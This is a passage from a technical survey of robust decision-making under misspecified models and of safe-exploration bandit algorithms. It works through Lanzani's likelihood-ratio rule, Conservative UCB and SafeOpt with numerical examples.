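To prove safety, Lanzani considers the actions whose true expected payoff is more than ε/2 below v, which can be called bad actions. The argument runs as follows:

1. By a law of large numbers, the average payoff approaches the average of the true expected payoffs of the actions taken. The agent is therefore ε-safe if it takes each bad action in less than some share φ of rounds. In the coin game with ε = 0.05, φ is about 0.8 per cent.
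2. Above some level of concern, which can be called L, the agent takes no bad action whatever it believes, because the criterion has come close to the worst case. In the coin game L is ln 9, or about 2.2, where even an agent certain of the 0.9 model stops betting Heads.
3. An agent that is nearly certain of models that are accurate about a bad action doesn't take it at any level of concern. Those models already show that the action earns less than v.
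4. An agent that keeps taking a bad action must therefore rely on models that are wrong about it by at least some amount J. If it does so in a share φ of rounds, the average LLR cannot fall below a fixed multiple of φJ. Lanzani sets c small enough for λ then to exceed L, which contradicts step 2.

The other property follows because, if some model is within δ of the truth for every action, λ eventually stays below 2δ/c. For small δ, the agent then behaves almost like an ordinary Bayesian, whose best models are nearly right about the actions it takes often. Actions outside S_ε therefore become rare.

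The theorem is narrower than Hannan's or Blackwell's because it assumes that each action has a fixed distribution of outcomes, and that the models and the truth agree on which outcomes are possible. The constant c also depends on the problem. Part 2 excludes only rules that are slower or faster than the average LLR on every history. It doesn't exclude a rule that stays within a constant factor of LLR/t, or a method that doesn't use Lanzani's criterion.

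### How large c can be

The theorem does not give a usable value of c. A short argument that is not in Lanzani's paper gives one for play that settles down. Suppose that the agent eventually takes the same action a in every round. Its beliefs concentrate on the models that fit best, each at a distance R* from the truth under a, and λ tends to R*/c. In the criterion, nature could pick the true distribution, which would cost it R*/λ = c. Nature picks whatever is worst for the agent, so

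V(a) ≤ E*[u(a, y)] + c.

The max-min action is worth at least v whatever nature picks. Since the agent prefers a, V(a) is at least v as well, and therefore

E*[u(a, y)] ≥ v − c.

(If R* is 0, the concern vanishes and the agent is right about what a earns, which is then at least v.) So c = ε is small enough for ε-safety. The same argument works if the agent keeps switching actions but the share of rounds it gives each one settles, because nature's cost then averages c across those actions.

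The coin game shows that this bound cannot be improved. With a true probability of 0.6, λ tends to R(0.6||0.4)/c, which equals (0.2 × ln 1.5)/c. The agent prefers Out once λ exceeds ln 1.5, which happens exactly when c is below 0.2. At c = 0.2 it may go on betting Tails and lose 0.2 a round, the most the bound allows.

Lanzani's proof also covers play that never settles in either sense, and its constant c is far smaller, about 0.00002 for ε = 0.05 in the coin game. A c this small makes the agent extremely sensitive to errors in its models. If the coin lands Heads 90.4 per cent of the time and the model predicts 90 per cent, λ rises to about 4. The agent then stays out forever and forgoes 0.81 a round. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows δ to be as small as necessary, but it shows that the second guarantee may be very weak.

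A c of 0.05 gives more reasonable results:

| True probability of Heads | Best fixed action earns | Bayesian earns | Concern λ | Agent with c = 0.05 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The rule prevents the loss at 0.6, but it also gives up large gains at 0.1 and 0.7, where the Bayesian bets on the correct side despite a badly wrong model. The likelihood ratio shows only that the model fits badly, not whether the error causes losses.

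### Rules that react too slowly or too fast

Lanzani proves part 2 with the same coin game and ε = 0.05. Rules that are slightly too lenient, such as λₜ = LLR/(ct ln t) with c = 0.05, are not safe. If the true probability is 0.6, the average LLR tends to 0.081, so λₜ is about 1.6/ln t and falls below ln 1.5 after about 55 tosses. From around then on, the agent bets Tails and loses 0.2 a round, like the Bayesian, whose concern is always 0.

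For rules that are too demanding, Lanzani uses a true probability of 0.9 + δ, with 0 < δ < 0.05. His example of such a rule is λₜ = LLR/√t, which he connects with the "law of small numbers", people's tendency to expect even short samples to match the true frequencies. If the model is exactly right, this rule does no lasting harm, because LLR grows far more slowly than √t. But any error in the model makes LLR grow in proportion to t, so λ grows without limit. With a true probability of 0.94, λ passes ln 9 after about 46,000 tosses, and the agent stays out from then on.

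Betting Heads would have earned 2(0.9 + δ) − 1 = 0.8 + 2δ a round, or 0.88 in this case. The printed proof gives this payoff as 0.2, but the error does not affect the conclusion, because the agent earns 0, which is below either figure by more than the proof requires. With c = 0.05, an agent using the likelihood-ratio rule has a concern of only 0.2 here and keeps betting Heads.

### Comparison with rules that use no models

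Exponential weights would earn nearly as much as the best fixed action in every row of the table for c = 0.05, including the row where the true probability is 0.6 and the best fixed action earns 0.2. When it is tuned for 10,000 tosses, its expected average payoff falls short of the best fixed action's by at most 0.0148. It needs the payoff table and the outcome of every round, but no models, prior or c. It also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the outcomes.

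Where outcomes depend on the action, an agent can use Exp3 instead. In the bandit example where Lanzani's agent gets stuck at 0, Exp3's expected average payoff over 10,000 rounds is at least about 0.64 out of a possible 0.7, because it keeps trying both actions.

Having models lets an agent learn faster when one of them is right. If the coin lands Heads with probability 0.9, the agent with c = 0.05 usually settles on betting Heads within 30 tosses and gives up less than 25 in total. Exponential weights tuned for 10,000 tosses gives up about 74, because it starts with equal weights and shifts them slowly. The difference is less than 0.01 per toss over 10,000 tosses, but it matters in a short game.

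Unlike Lanzani's rule, exponential weights also remains safe when the environment reacts to the agent. With c = 0.05, Lanzani's agent bets Tails while the share of Heads so far is between about 0.30 and 0.50, and stays out when it is slightly above 0.50. Suppose the coin shows Heads whenever the agent is about to bet Tails, and Tails whenever it is about to stay out. Once the share of Heads is near 0.50, it remains there. The agent then bets in about half of all rounds and loses every bet, so its average payoff is about −0.5 a round. A smaller c hardly helps, because the point at which the agent stops betting only moves towards 0.4, and the average loss falls towards 0.4 a round.

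## 2022–2026: long-run behaviour under the likelihood-ratio rule, and the evidence

Safety limits how much an agent can lose, but it does not determine which actions the agent ends up taking. Lanzani shows that those actions depend on how the agent's concern for misspecification, λ, responds to the average log-likelihood ratio LLR/t, which measures how badly even the best model fits the data.

### Where the agent can settle

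An action is a limit action if there is a positive probability that the agent eventually takes it in every round. If none of the agent's models is exactly right about that action, Lanzani proves the following:

| Type of agent | Limit action must be | Coin game, true probability of Heads 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: λ becomes negligible relative to LLR/t | A Berk–Nash equilibrium | Bet Tails, earning −0.2 |
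| Demanding: LLR/t becomes negligible relative to λ | A maxmin equilibrium | Stay out, earning 0 |
| Likelihood-ratio rule: λ = LLR/(ct) | A c-robust equilibrium | Stay out if c is below 0.2, otherwise bet Tails |

In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent fully trusts its best-fitting models. In a maxmin equilibrium, it takes the action with the best worst case among all outcomes its models consider possible. A c-robust equilibrium is an action a* that has the highest robust value when the agent believes only in the models that fit best under a* and its concern is

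λ = min over q of R(p*||q)/c,

where p* and q are the true and predicted distributions of outcomes under a*.

The agent's caution therefore matches the misfit at the action it has settled on. Two agents with the same models and the same c can end up differently cautious if early luck leads them to different actions. If one of the agent's models is exactly right about the action it settles on, its concern fades, but it may still be wrong about other actions, as in the bandit example where it gets stuck at 0.

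### A central bank that keeps changing policy

Sometimes no action can be a limit action. Lanzani's example is a central bank that can accept higher inflation to reduce unemployment (the aggressive policy) or keep inflation low (the conservative policy). The bank's models omit the fact that the aggressive policy also makes inflation more variable. The models fit perfectly under the conservative policy, so the bank's concern about misspecification falls and it tries the aggressive policy. The models then fit badly, its concern rises and it returns to the conservative policy.

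For this to happen, a very worried bank must prefer the conservative policy. Lanzani assumes it does, because he assigns the worst possible outcome to the aggressive policy. But under his equations, whenever the trade-off is large enough to tempt a trusting bank to choose the aggressive policy, the worst loss comes under the conservative one, when an unexpected fall in inflation raises unemployment. The mechanism doesn't depend on these equations, and can be shown with a simpler example of a bank.

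Suppose the aggressive policy pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while the conservative policy always pays 0.4. The bank's only model puts the chance of success at 0.7, but the true chance is 0.3. A bank that trusts its model always chooses the aggressive policy and averages 0.3. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, the bank prefers the conservative policy once λ exceeds about 2.62. The misfit is 0 under the conservative policy and 0.339 under the aggressive one. With c = 0.05, λ would rise to 6.8 if the bank always used the aggressive policy and fall to 0 if it always used the conservative one, so the bank can't settle on either.

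Lanzani describes such behaviour with a mixed c-robust equilibrium, in which λ depends on the average misfit, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. If the bank is aggressive in a share α of rounds, it is indifferent between the policies when

α × 0.339/0.05 = 2.62,

which gives α = 0.39. Lanzani proves that a mixed equilibrium always exists and that if the shares settle, they settle at one. But he does not prove that they settle.

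At these shares the bank averages 0.36, which is within c of the 0.4 it could secure. Lanzani points out that an agent in this position has little incentive to break the cycle, because it comes to see the policies as almost equally good. They are equal only in the bank's cautious valuation, and the conservative policy actually earns 0.1 more.

Lanzani considers the model consistent with the cycles in monetary policy that Thomas Sargent documented. This is weak support for the model, because other mechanisms also produce cycles. Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist who has a wrong model of demand and no concern for misspecification can switch prices forever.

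### Fear of simple disasters

Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, try to remove the cycles by making the agent worry more about simple disasters than about complicated ones. Under a model q, their agent values an action at

min over p of {E_p[u(a, y)] + R(p||q)/λ + μλH(p)},

where H(p) is the entropy of p and μ is the agent's aversion to complexity. Entropy is high when a distribution spreads its probability widely, so the extra term makes diffuse worst cases more costly for nature. For the policy that pays 1 or 0, with λ = 1 and a predicted success rate of 0.7, nature lowers the success rate to 0.462 if μ = 0 and to 0.437 if μ = 0.4. A policy with a constant payoff has no bad state on which nature could concentrate, so complexity aversion tends to favour it.

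Their main theorem concerns one safe and one risky action. It assumes that λ stays within a fixed range in every equilibrium where the agent sometimes takes the risky action. It also assumes that whenever the risky action looks at least as good as the safe one, its worst case has lower entropy by some minimum amount. Then, if μ is above some threshold, the agent takes only the safe action in the long run. They illustrate this with a central bank that stops alternating between a fixed exchange rate and a managed float.

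The theorem is seriously limited because it also requires μ to stay below a cap and does not ensure that the threshold lies below this cap. In the example with payoffs of 1, 0 and 0.4, no value of μ ends the switching. The model fits the conservative policy perfectly, so under that policy λ and the complexity term both fall towards 0, and the aggressive policy looks better again. With μ = 0.14, close to the cap, the bank is aggressive in about 29 per cent of rounds instead of 39.

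Even where complexity aversion ends the cycles, it may leave the agent worse off. If the true chance of success were 0.5 and c were 0.02, the bank would be aggressive in about 60 per cent of rounds and its payoff would average 0.46. Settling on the conservative policy would reduce this to 0.4.

### A taxpayer who works too much

The likelihood-ratio rule can also correct a mistake that a trusting agent would never discover. Lanzani adapts an example from Esponda and Pouzo, in which a taxpayer chooses between earning 1 and earning 2. The average tax rate is 25 per cent on the lower income and 50 per cent on the higher one, and the extra work costs 0.4. The expected payoffs are

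1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and 2 − 1 − 0.4 = 0.6,

so it is better to earn 1. But the taxpayer believes that one rate applies to all incomes. While earning 2, she estimates this rate at 50 per cent and concludes that earning 1 would leave her only 0.5. Her estimate for the higher income is correct, and 0.6 is more than 0.5, so she keeps working too much. This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

The actual tax rate also varies at random, with a variance of 1, but her model has a variance of 2. The misfit is ln √2 + 1/4 − 1/2, or about 0.1. With c = 0.1, her concern λ is therefore about 1. The random part of her tax bill grows with her income, so the robust criterion subtracts about 1 from the value of the lower income and 4 from that of the higher one. The values become −0.5 and −3.4, and she switches to the lower income. (The paper prints c = 10 and −1.4, but its other figures require these values.)

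How far the rule corrects her depends on c. If c is below about 0.83, she settles on the lower income, and if it is above about 2.9, she can stay at the higher one. Between those values she keeps switching, and with c = 1 she chooses the higher income about a fifth of the time.

As long as she always earns 2, a flat rate of 50 per cent predicts her average bill exactly, so the misfit comes entirely from the wrong variance. The correction therefore has little to do with her mistake about the tax schedule. If she had the variance right, the misfit would be 0 and she would keep working too much.

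Lanzani proves more generally that when returns diminish and the agent believes they are constant, the likelihood-ratio rule never leads to a higher action than a Berk–Nash equilibrium. He describes this as reducing the bias, but the agent may then choose too low an action. If the extra work cost only 0.2, earning 2 would be the better choice, worth 0.8, but with c = 0.1 the taxpayer would still choose to earn 1.

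### A buyer who bids too little

Caution makes matters worse when the agent's mistake already leads it to do too little. Lanzani considers a buyer who bids for an object, pays the bid if it is at least the seller's asking price, and otherwise gets nothing. Sellers ask more for better objects, but the buyer believes price and quality are independent, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

For instance, suppose the object is worth 0 or 5 to the buyer and the seller asks 1 or 2, with each value and each price equally likely. In 70 per cent of cases, either the object is worthless and the price is low, or the object is valuable and the price is high. The misfit of the buyer's model is then 0.082, so with c = 0.1 the concern λ is 0.82.

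| Bid | Payoff the buyer expects | Actual average payoff | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.18 |

The best bid is 2. A buyer that trusts its model bids 1, not realising that the objects it gets at this price are mostly worthless, and earns 0.25 on average. A cautious buyer notices that the model fits badly and bids 0. This is safe, but it earns nothing and is further from the best bid than the trusting buyer's bid of 1.

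### What people do

Lanzani knew of no experiment that directly tests whether people become more cautious when their models fit badly, so he relied on two studies that economists had designed for other purposes.

Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020), in *Measuring “Schmeduling”*, studied how people perceive the US income tax. About 4,200 taxpayers, an approximately representative sample, estimated the tax owed by an imaginary person much like themselves at various incomes, with incentives for accuracy. Some people "iron" the tax schedule by applying their own average rate to every income, so they overestimate the tax on poorer people and underestimate it on richer people. In the example above, a taxpayer who earns 2 and pays 1 would expect someone who earns 1 to pay 0.5, but the correct amount is 0.25.

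Rees-Jones and Taubinsky estimated that 43 per cent of taxpayers iron, with estimates ranging from 24 to 58 per cent across subgroups. They found no sign of "spotlighting", where people apply the tax rate on their last dollar to all other incomes. A model with only ironers and people who forecast correctly also predicted how much taxpayers underestimate their marginal rate on average.

This is good evidence that many people hold the belief in Lanzani's example. Lanzani also cites the study as showing that 20 per cent fewer people act on the belief than hold it, as his theory would predict if people rely less on a model that fits poorly. By his account, Rees-Jones and Taubinsky note that the data would fit equally well if everyone ironed but responded too weakly to the resulting belief, and he regards both readings as compatible with his theory. But people might also respond weakly because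 they can't easily change their working hours, and the forecasting task does not measure whether they notice a poor fit. Rees-Jones and Taubinsky advise caution in predicting behaviour from beliefs stated in a survey.

The other study concerns base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging new evidence. Suppose 15 per cent of projects succeed and a test gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. After a positive test, the chance of success is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), or 41 per cent, but someone who neglects the base rate would say 80 per cent.

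*Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) examined in a laboratory whether feedback corrects such errors. A 2020 version of the paper compared a group in which most people began with base-rate neglect to a control group that could learn from similar feedback but could not make this error. Learning in the first group was slow and still incomplete after 200 rounds. Lanzani reports that the control group came significantly closer to optimal choices. The first group's average answers ended up between those of base-rate neglect and an even split between the outcomes. Lanzani interprets this as people keeping their model but relying on it less.

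The study clearly shows that wrong models can survive a lot of contrary data, but less clearly that people became cautious. After a positive test in the example, an estimate that falls from 80 per cent towards 50 also moves towards the correct 41, so caution looks the same as slow learning. A negative test would distinguish them, because the correct answer is then about 4 per cent and base-rate neglect gives 20. A learner would lower the estimate from 20, while a cautious person would raise it towards 50.

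Esponda and colleagues also suggest that wrong models make people confident in their first answers, so they pay less attention to feedback. This explanation fits badly with Lanzani's theory. An earlier abstract of the same study reports that a summary of past results eliminated base-rate neglect. An agent who follows the likelihood-ratio rule would not need such a summary, because it automatically tracks how well its models fit the data.

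### Random exploration with wrong models

Many practical learning programs neither test how well their models fit nor always take the action that currently looks best. One example is Thompson sampling, where the agent acts on a model drawn at random from its current beliefs. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out what happens when there are two actions and two models, both possibly wrong, that disagree about which action is best. The outcome depends on which model fits better under each action:

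- If each model fits better when the agent takes the action that is best under that model, beliefs converge to one of the models. Chance determines which, and the agent may take the worse action forever.
- If one model fits better under both actions, beliefs converge to it.
- If each model fits worse when the agent takes the action that is best under that model, beliefs never converge, and the agent keeps taking both actions.

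They apply this to a firm that sets a price and observes demand. Suppose the firm believes that demand is either 12 − p or 8 − p at price p. The price with the highest revenue is then 6 under the high-demand model and 4 under the low-demand model. True demand also depends on chance, with these averages:

| True average demand | At price 6 (models predict 6 or 2) | At price 4 (models predict 8 or 4) | Long-run behaviour |
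|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 − 0.5p | 4.5, closer to the high-demand model | 5.5, closer to the low-demand model | Settles on one price |
| 12.5 − 1.5p | 3.5, closer to the low-demand model | 6.5, closer to the high-demand model | Keeps switching |

In the first market, a price of 6 brings in 27 a round and a price of 4 brings in 22, so a firm that settles on 4 earns 5 less a round than it could. In the second market, a price of 4 brings in 26 and a price of 6 brings in 21. There, the evidence against each model is equally strong when the firm charges the price that model recommends, so the firm charges each price half the time and averages 23.5 a round.

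Dai and colleagues list zero average regret when one model fits better under both actions, but this holds only if that model is right about which action is better. In the coin game with a true probability of 0.6, the 0.4 model fits better whichever side the agent bets on, so Thompson sampling settles on Tails and loses 0.2 a round. Adding Out as an option would not help, because Out is not the best action under either model and the agent would never take it.

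### Looking ahead and choosing c

Lanzani's agent considers only the current round, and it is not obvious how to make it look ahead. Under the most direct extension, it might plan to take one action after a certain observation and then prefer another when the observation arrives. One remedy is to define the value of each decision recursively, in terms of the value of the next. For this approach, Lanzani points to a characterisation by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues in the limit where the agent is extremely patient. Another remedy, which he leaves to future work, is to accept that the agent's preferences may change and treat its present and future selves as players in a game.

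How to choose c is also unresolved. No single value could suit every decision problem, because c is measured in units of payoff. An agent that counts its earnings in cents instead of dollars needs a c 100 times as large to make the same choices.

Earlier work suggests other ways to set the degree of caution. Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite proposed choosing it to maximise the true average payoff, which makes the agent consistent when its model is right. But this requires knowing how the agent would fare at each level of caution. Evan Anderson, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent instead used a fixed level of caution, based on how often a statistical test would confuse the agent's model with the worst case it fears. This requires less knowledge of the environment, but the level of caution no longer responds to how well the model fits.

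## 2015–2026: safe exploration in bandit problems

A guarantee about the long-run average leaves an agent almost free to explore, because losses in a vanishing share of rounds don't lower the limit. But if those losses all come at the start, they could bankrupt a company or injure a patient. Researchers have therefore studied two stricter demands, a floor under the running total at every time and a floor under every single round. With a floor of 0.45, the three demands compare as follows:

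| Demand | Condition | Pays 0 for 1,000 rounds, then 0.5 forever | Pays 0.5 nine times, then 0, and repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | The average is at least 0.45 in the limit | Meets it | Meets it |
| Running total | The total after t rounds is at least 0.45t, for every t | Fails | Meets it |
| Every round | Each action taken has an expected payoff of at least 0.45 | Fails | Fails |

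### Saving up for a risky trial

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new content for its website but can't afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its current revenue at any time. The existing page is the baseline, with expected payoff μ₀. There are K alternatives with expected payoffs between 0 and 1. If μ(s) is the expected payoff of the action taken in round s, the agent must ensure with high probability that

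μ(1) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t for every t,

where α is the tolerated loss. The left side minus the right side is the agent's budget. Each baseline round adds αμ₀ to it, and a trial that earns nothing uses up (1 − α)μ₀. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, these amounts are 0.05 and 0.45, so nine baseline rounds pay for one trial that might earn 0.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, applies this test in every round:

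1. It computes an upper and a lower confidence bound for the payoff of each alternative. The lower bound is never below 0.
2. It picks the action with the highest upper bound as its candidate.
3. It works out what the budget would be after taking the candidate, valuing the candidate and all past trials at their current lower bounds.
4. If this budget is not negative, it takes the candidate. Otherwise it takes the baseline.

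An untried action has a lower bound of 0, so the agent first tries one in round 10. One noisy payoff hardly narrows the bounds, so the agent must play the baseline for another nine rounds before the next trial. With four alternatives, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a permitted failure probability of 1 in 10,000, an action with a mean payoff of 0.6 needs about 50 trials before its lower bound rises above 0. From then on the budget grows faster, because the agent also revalues earlier trials at the higher bound. After about 800 trials the lower bound reaches 0.45, and further trials no longer use up the budget.

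### What the floor costs

The obvious alternative is to save first and learn later. The agent plays the baseline until its budget covers the worst-case regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm. Over 10,000 rounds with the same numbers, and ignoring constant factors, this takes about 13,500 baseline rounds, so the agent never starts learning. Conservative UCB avoids the long wait. Its regret against the best action over n rounds is at most of order

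√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows slowly with n. The first term is the usual price of learning, and the floor adds only the second, which matters less and less as n grows. Saving first would instead multiply the usual price by about 1/(αμ₀).

Wu and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the payoffs. If Δᵢ is how far action i falls short of the best action, regret is at most

Σ (4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ) + 2(K + 1)Δ₀/(αμ₀) + (6L/(αμ₀)) Σ Δ₀/max{Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ},

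where the first sum runs over the inferior alternatives and the last over all alternatives. In their simulations, the baseline paid 0.5, one alternative 0.6 and three others 0.4. After a million rounds, the bound for α = 0.1 is about 8,450, and the baseline rounds account for some 7,000 of it. An agent that never left the baseline would lose 100,000. But after 10,000 rounds the bound is about 6,500, more than the 2,000 that the worst possible choices would lose.

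The simulation results are more encouraging than the bound. Wu and colleagues found that, averaged over about 4,000 runs, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the same algorithm without a floor. It made little difference if the algorithm also had to estimate μ₀. An earlier algorithm of Lattimore's had low regret but fell below the floor in the early rounds.

No algorithm can avoid the extra cost entirely. For some payoffs, the expected regret of any agent that meets the floor is at least

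max{K/(51.5αμ₀), √(Kn)/7.2}.

The floor determines this lower bound only if α is very small. With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and μ₀ = 0.5, α must be below about 0.6 per cent. The bound holds even if the agent must meet the floor only in the last round. If α shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the permitted loss is constant, and the agent faces the trade-off in Lattimore's frontier.

Wu and colleagues' guarantee is far weaker when the alternatives' payoffs are chosen adversarially and the baseline's payoff is fixed at μ₀. The extra term in their bound grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀). With four actions and the same μ₀ and α, the bound is still 0.27 per round after a billion rounds. They leave open whether a better algorithm or a better proof could improve it.

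In this hostile version, μ₀ is the max-min value, in both pure and mixed strategies, because every other action may pay 0. The floor therefore secures 90 per cent of the max-min value at all times. If the agent doesn't know μ₀, however, the baseline might pay almost nothing, and the floor then guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as this familiar action.

A percentage floor also depends on where zero is on the payoff scale. In Heads, Tails or Out, staying out has a payoff of 0, so it never adds to the budget and the agent can never bet. Adding 1 to every payoff doesn't change the game, but nine rounds of staying out now add enough to the budget to allow one losing bet.

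### When the baseline teaches nothing

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the percentage floor to a baseline policy whose action and payoff change from round to round, as a company's existing strategy might for different customers. Its safety test does not carry over to every kind of feedback. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), the agent shows a user two items and learns only which one the user prefers. Showing the baseline item twice is safe, but the user then picks either copy with equal probability, so the agent learns nothing. Copying the old test can therefore make regret grow in proportion to T, even if the agent knows exactly how much users like the baseline. The paper instead pairs the baseline with an unknown item. This is always safe because the floor applies to the better item of each pair, and the user's choice gives the agent information.

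In *SHPRR* (2026), the baseline is an incumbent policy used only for comparison. The agent can't return to it and must recommend one of the other actions at the end. The running total of μ₀ minus the actual payoff must stay within a fixed budget after every trial. This protects against bad luck as well as bad choices, unlike Wu and colleagues' constraint, which counts only expected payoffs.

### Fixed allowances

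A 10 per cent tolerance on a baseline of 0.5 permits a loss of 500 over 10,000 rounds. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) objects that such losses can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, and aims for an almost constant allowance. Under bandit feedback, Müller and colleagues' algorithm achieves such an allowance for baselines that play every action with probability at least δ, and its regret against the best action is of order √T/δ. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) reduces this regret to order √(T/δ), which is a tenfold improvement when δ = 0.01 and matches Müller and colleagues' lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

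Requiring a baseline to play every action is impractical when actions are combinations. A delivery company may have millions of possible routes but only a few thousand road segments. In *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) require only that the baseline use every segment with positive probability, if the agent sees the delay on each segment it travels. For example, if the baseline chooses at random between a route made of segments 1 and 2 and a route made of segments 2 and 3, the agent can estimate the delay on a route made of segments 1 and 3, which it has never taken.

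The DUET algorithm mixes the baseline with a learner and runs two tests on estimated losses. If the learner's regret exceeds its current budget, DUET doubles the budget and restarts with less weight on the learner. Otherwise, if the baseline falls behind the best fixed route by more than four times the budget, DUET doubles the learner's weight. The expected loss relative to the baseline grows only like log T, and regret against the best route grows like √T up to logarithmic factors, even in a hostile environment. If delays follow a fixed distribution with a single best route, regret grows only like a power of log T. The agent does not need to know the horizon or which kind of environment it faces.

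Hu and colleagues also explain why the logarithmic factors can't all disappear. Even-Dar and colleagues proved in 2008 that an agent with regret of exactly order √T against the best action must also lose about √T to a uniform mixture of the actions in the worst case, even with full feedback and only two actions. If the baseline is a max-min mixture, DUET's guarantee keeps the expected total within about log T of the mixed max-min value. This is much tighter than a percentage floor, but it applies to the expected total at each horizon, so an individual run can still go badly.

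### A floor under every round

Surplus payoff from earlier rounds does not help when every round must meet a minimum payoff. The agent may take an action only if it already has good reason to think the action is safe. It therefore needs at least one known safe action to start from, and an assumption that connects the payoffs of different actions. Without that assumption, the agent could learn nothing about the other actions by taking the safe one.

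Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, assume that similar actions have similar payoffs. Suppose a machine has settings 0 to 12, the payoff must never fall below h = 1, and it changes by at most 1 from one setting to the next. The agent knows that setting 0 is safe. Without noise, it can proceed like this:

| Setting tried | Payoff | Highest setting this proves safe |
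|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |

The agent can't go past setting 6, because it can't show that any higher setting is safe. If setting 7 has a payoff of 0.5 and payoffs then rise steadily to 5.5 at setting 12, the agent never finds the best setting. Its benchmark is therefore the best setting it can reach safely, which here has a payoff of 4. Because of the floor, the agent gets 1.5 less per round than the true optimum would give, forever.

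With noisy payoffs, their algorithm SafeOpt works with confidence intervals. It models the payoffs as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, which gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting. If ℓ(x) is the lower bound at setting x, C the largest possible change per unit of distance (the Lipschitz constant) and d the distance, then each round has three steps:

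1. The algorithm adds a setting x′ to the safe set if ℓ(x) − C·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some safe setting x.
2. It marks the safe settings that might be the best, and those that would enlarge the safe set if their payoffs were as high as their upper bounds.
3. It tries the marked setting with the widest interval.

With probability 1 − δ, the algorithm never tries a setting with an expected payoff below h. After a finite number of rounds, it also identifies a setting whose expected payoff is within ε of the best it can reach when it knows payoffs to within ε. The number of rounds it needs grows roughly with the number of reachable settings divided by ε².

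The floor h is the pure max-min value given what the agent knows at the start. The initial setting yields at least h, and any other setting might yield less. As data rule out possible payoff functions, the max-min value rises. At the end, SafeOpt recommends the setting with the highest lower bound, which is the max-min action for the functions that remain plausible.

### How SafeOpt performed

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions over a grid of 50 by 50 points, with 100 safe starting points each. After 100 rounds, it had lower average regret than a simpler rule that always took the safe point with the highest upper bound. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it skipped low-payoff points at the edge of the safe set. A standard algorithm without a floor often tried unsafe points.

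A second test used existing ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, with the mean rating as the floor. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the floor, while the standard algorithm's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. SafeOpt did make a few unsafe recommendations elsewhere in this test. A third test used 351 recorded stimulations of injured rats' spinal cords, with 126 electrode configurations. The standard algorithm soon chose a configuration that produced too weak a muscle response, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

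The guarantee depends on margins of error that are far too wide for practical use. After 100 rounds, the formula in the theorem multiplies the standard deviation by more than 360, even if the term for the complexity of the payoff function is only 1 and δ is 0.05. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that all known implementations use a constant instead, usually 2. The formula also requires a bound on the function's norm, which measures its roughness. Engineers have no known way to derive this bound from what they usually know about a machine. In simulations, setting the bound too low led to significant safety violations.

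The paper's alternative, LoSBO, certifies settings as safe using only the Lipschitz constant and a limit E on the noise. In the example above, a measured payoff of 4 with E = 0.5 certifies settings only up to two steps away, instead of three. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applied this approach to a safety-critical control problem in a vehicle. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead computes a deliberately high estimate of the norm from data, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Another weakness of SafeOpt is that it enlarges the safe set in every direction, including those already known to be poor. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) proposes a rule that expands the set only towards settings that might be optimal.

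### Learning where the limit lies

A linear model lets the agent generalise much further from a few trials. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) treats an action as a vector x with expected loss θ·x and requires every action to satisfy θ·Bx ≤ c. The agent knows B and c but not θ. One motivating example is a power company that changes its customers' demand without overloading the grid.

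Suppose that an action of size x in some direction adds 0.25x to the load on a power line, and the limit is 0.2. At first the agent knows only that the load rises by at most 1 per unit. As it learns the true rate, it can take larger actions:

| Margin of error in the estimated rate | Largest action known to be safe |
|---|---|
| No data | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.80 |

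The algorithm takes random actions from the initial safe set for T′ rounds. It then takes the action that looks best under the most favourable plausible θ, but only among actions that are safe under every plausible θ. If the best action has size 0.6, it becomes available once the margin of error is below 0.083, and the safety restriction then adds no further regret. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is then of order √T, as it would be without the limit. But to choose T′, the agent has to know how much room the best action leaves below the limit.

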